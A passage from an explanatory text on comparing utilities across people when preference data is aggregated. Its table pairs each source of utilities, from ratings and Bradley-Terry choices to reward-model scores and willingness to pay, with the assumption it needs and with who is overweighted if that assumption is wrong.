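All these questions show how a person trades one thing off against another, but not how much that person has at stake compared with somebody else. A person's choices depend only on the product of their utility gaps and choice sharpness, whether they compare two responses or choose among three. Each source therefore needs an assumption that makes utilities comparable across people. The table includes willingness to pay, which Whitfill and Slocum measured.

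| Source of utilities | Assumption that makes people comparable | Who counts for too much if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The same number means the same utility | People who exaggerate |
| Choices fitted with Bradley-Terry | Everyone is equally consistent for a given utility gap | Careful choosers |
| Feature weights of equal size | Everyone has the same amount at stake overall | People with little at stake |
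| Reward-model scores | A point means the same in every model | Models with widely spread scores |
| Response times | The same gap speeds up everyone equally | Fast deciders |
| Willingness to pay | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | Rich people |

Researchers can partly test some of these assumptions. Calibration questions, such as the one about the grey circle, can identify people who exaggerate, and income data can show whether rich labellers offer more money. But after correcting for these differences, a developer still has to decide what counts as an equal amount of utility for two people.

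Giving everyone weights of equal size can also be a principle of fairness, since each person then has the same total influence regardless of need. The election simulations similarly gave every voter's ballot the same range. A developer who accepts this principle doesn't need to measure how much people have at stake, but one who wants to give more help to people with greater needs does. In the college-admissions example, the second developer would have to judge whether the low-income students' stakes are above or below 64% of the other users' stakes.
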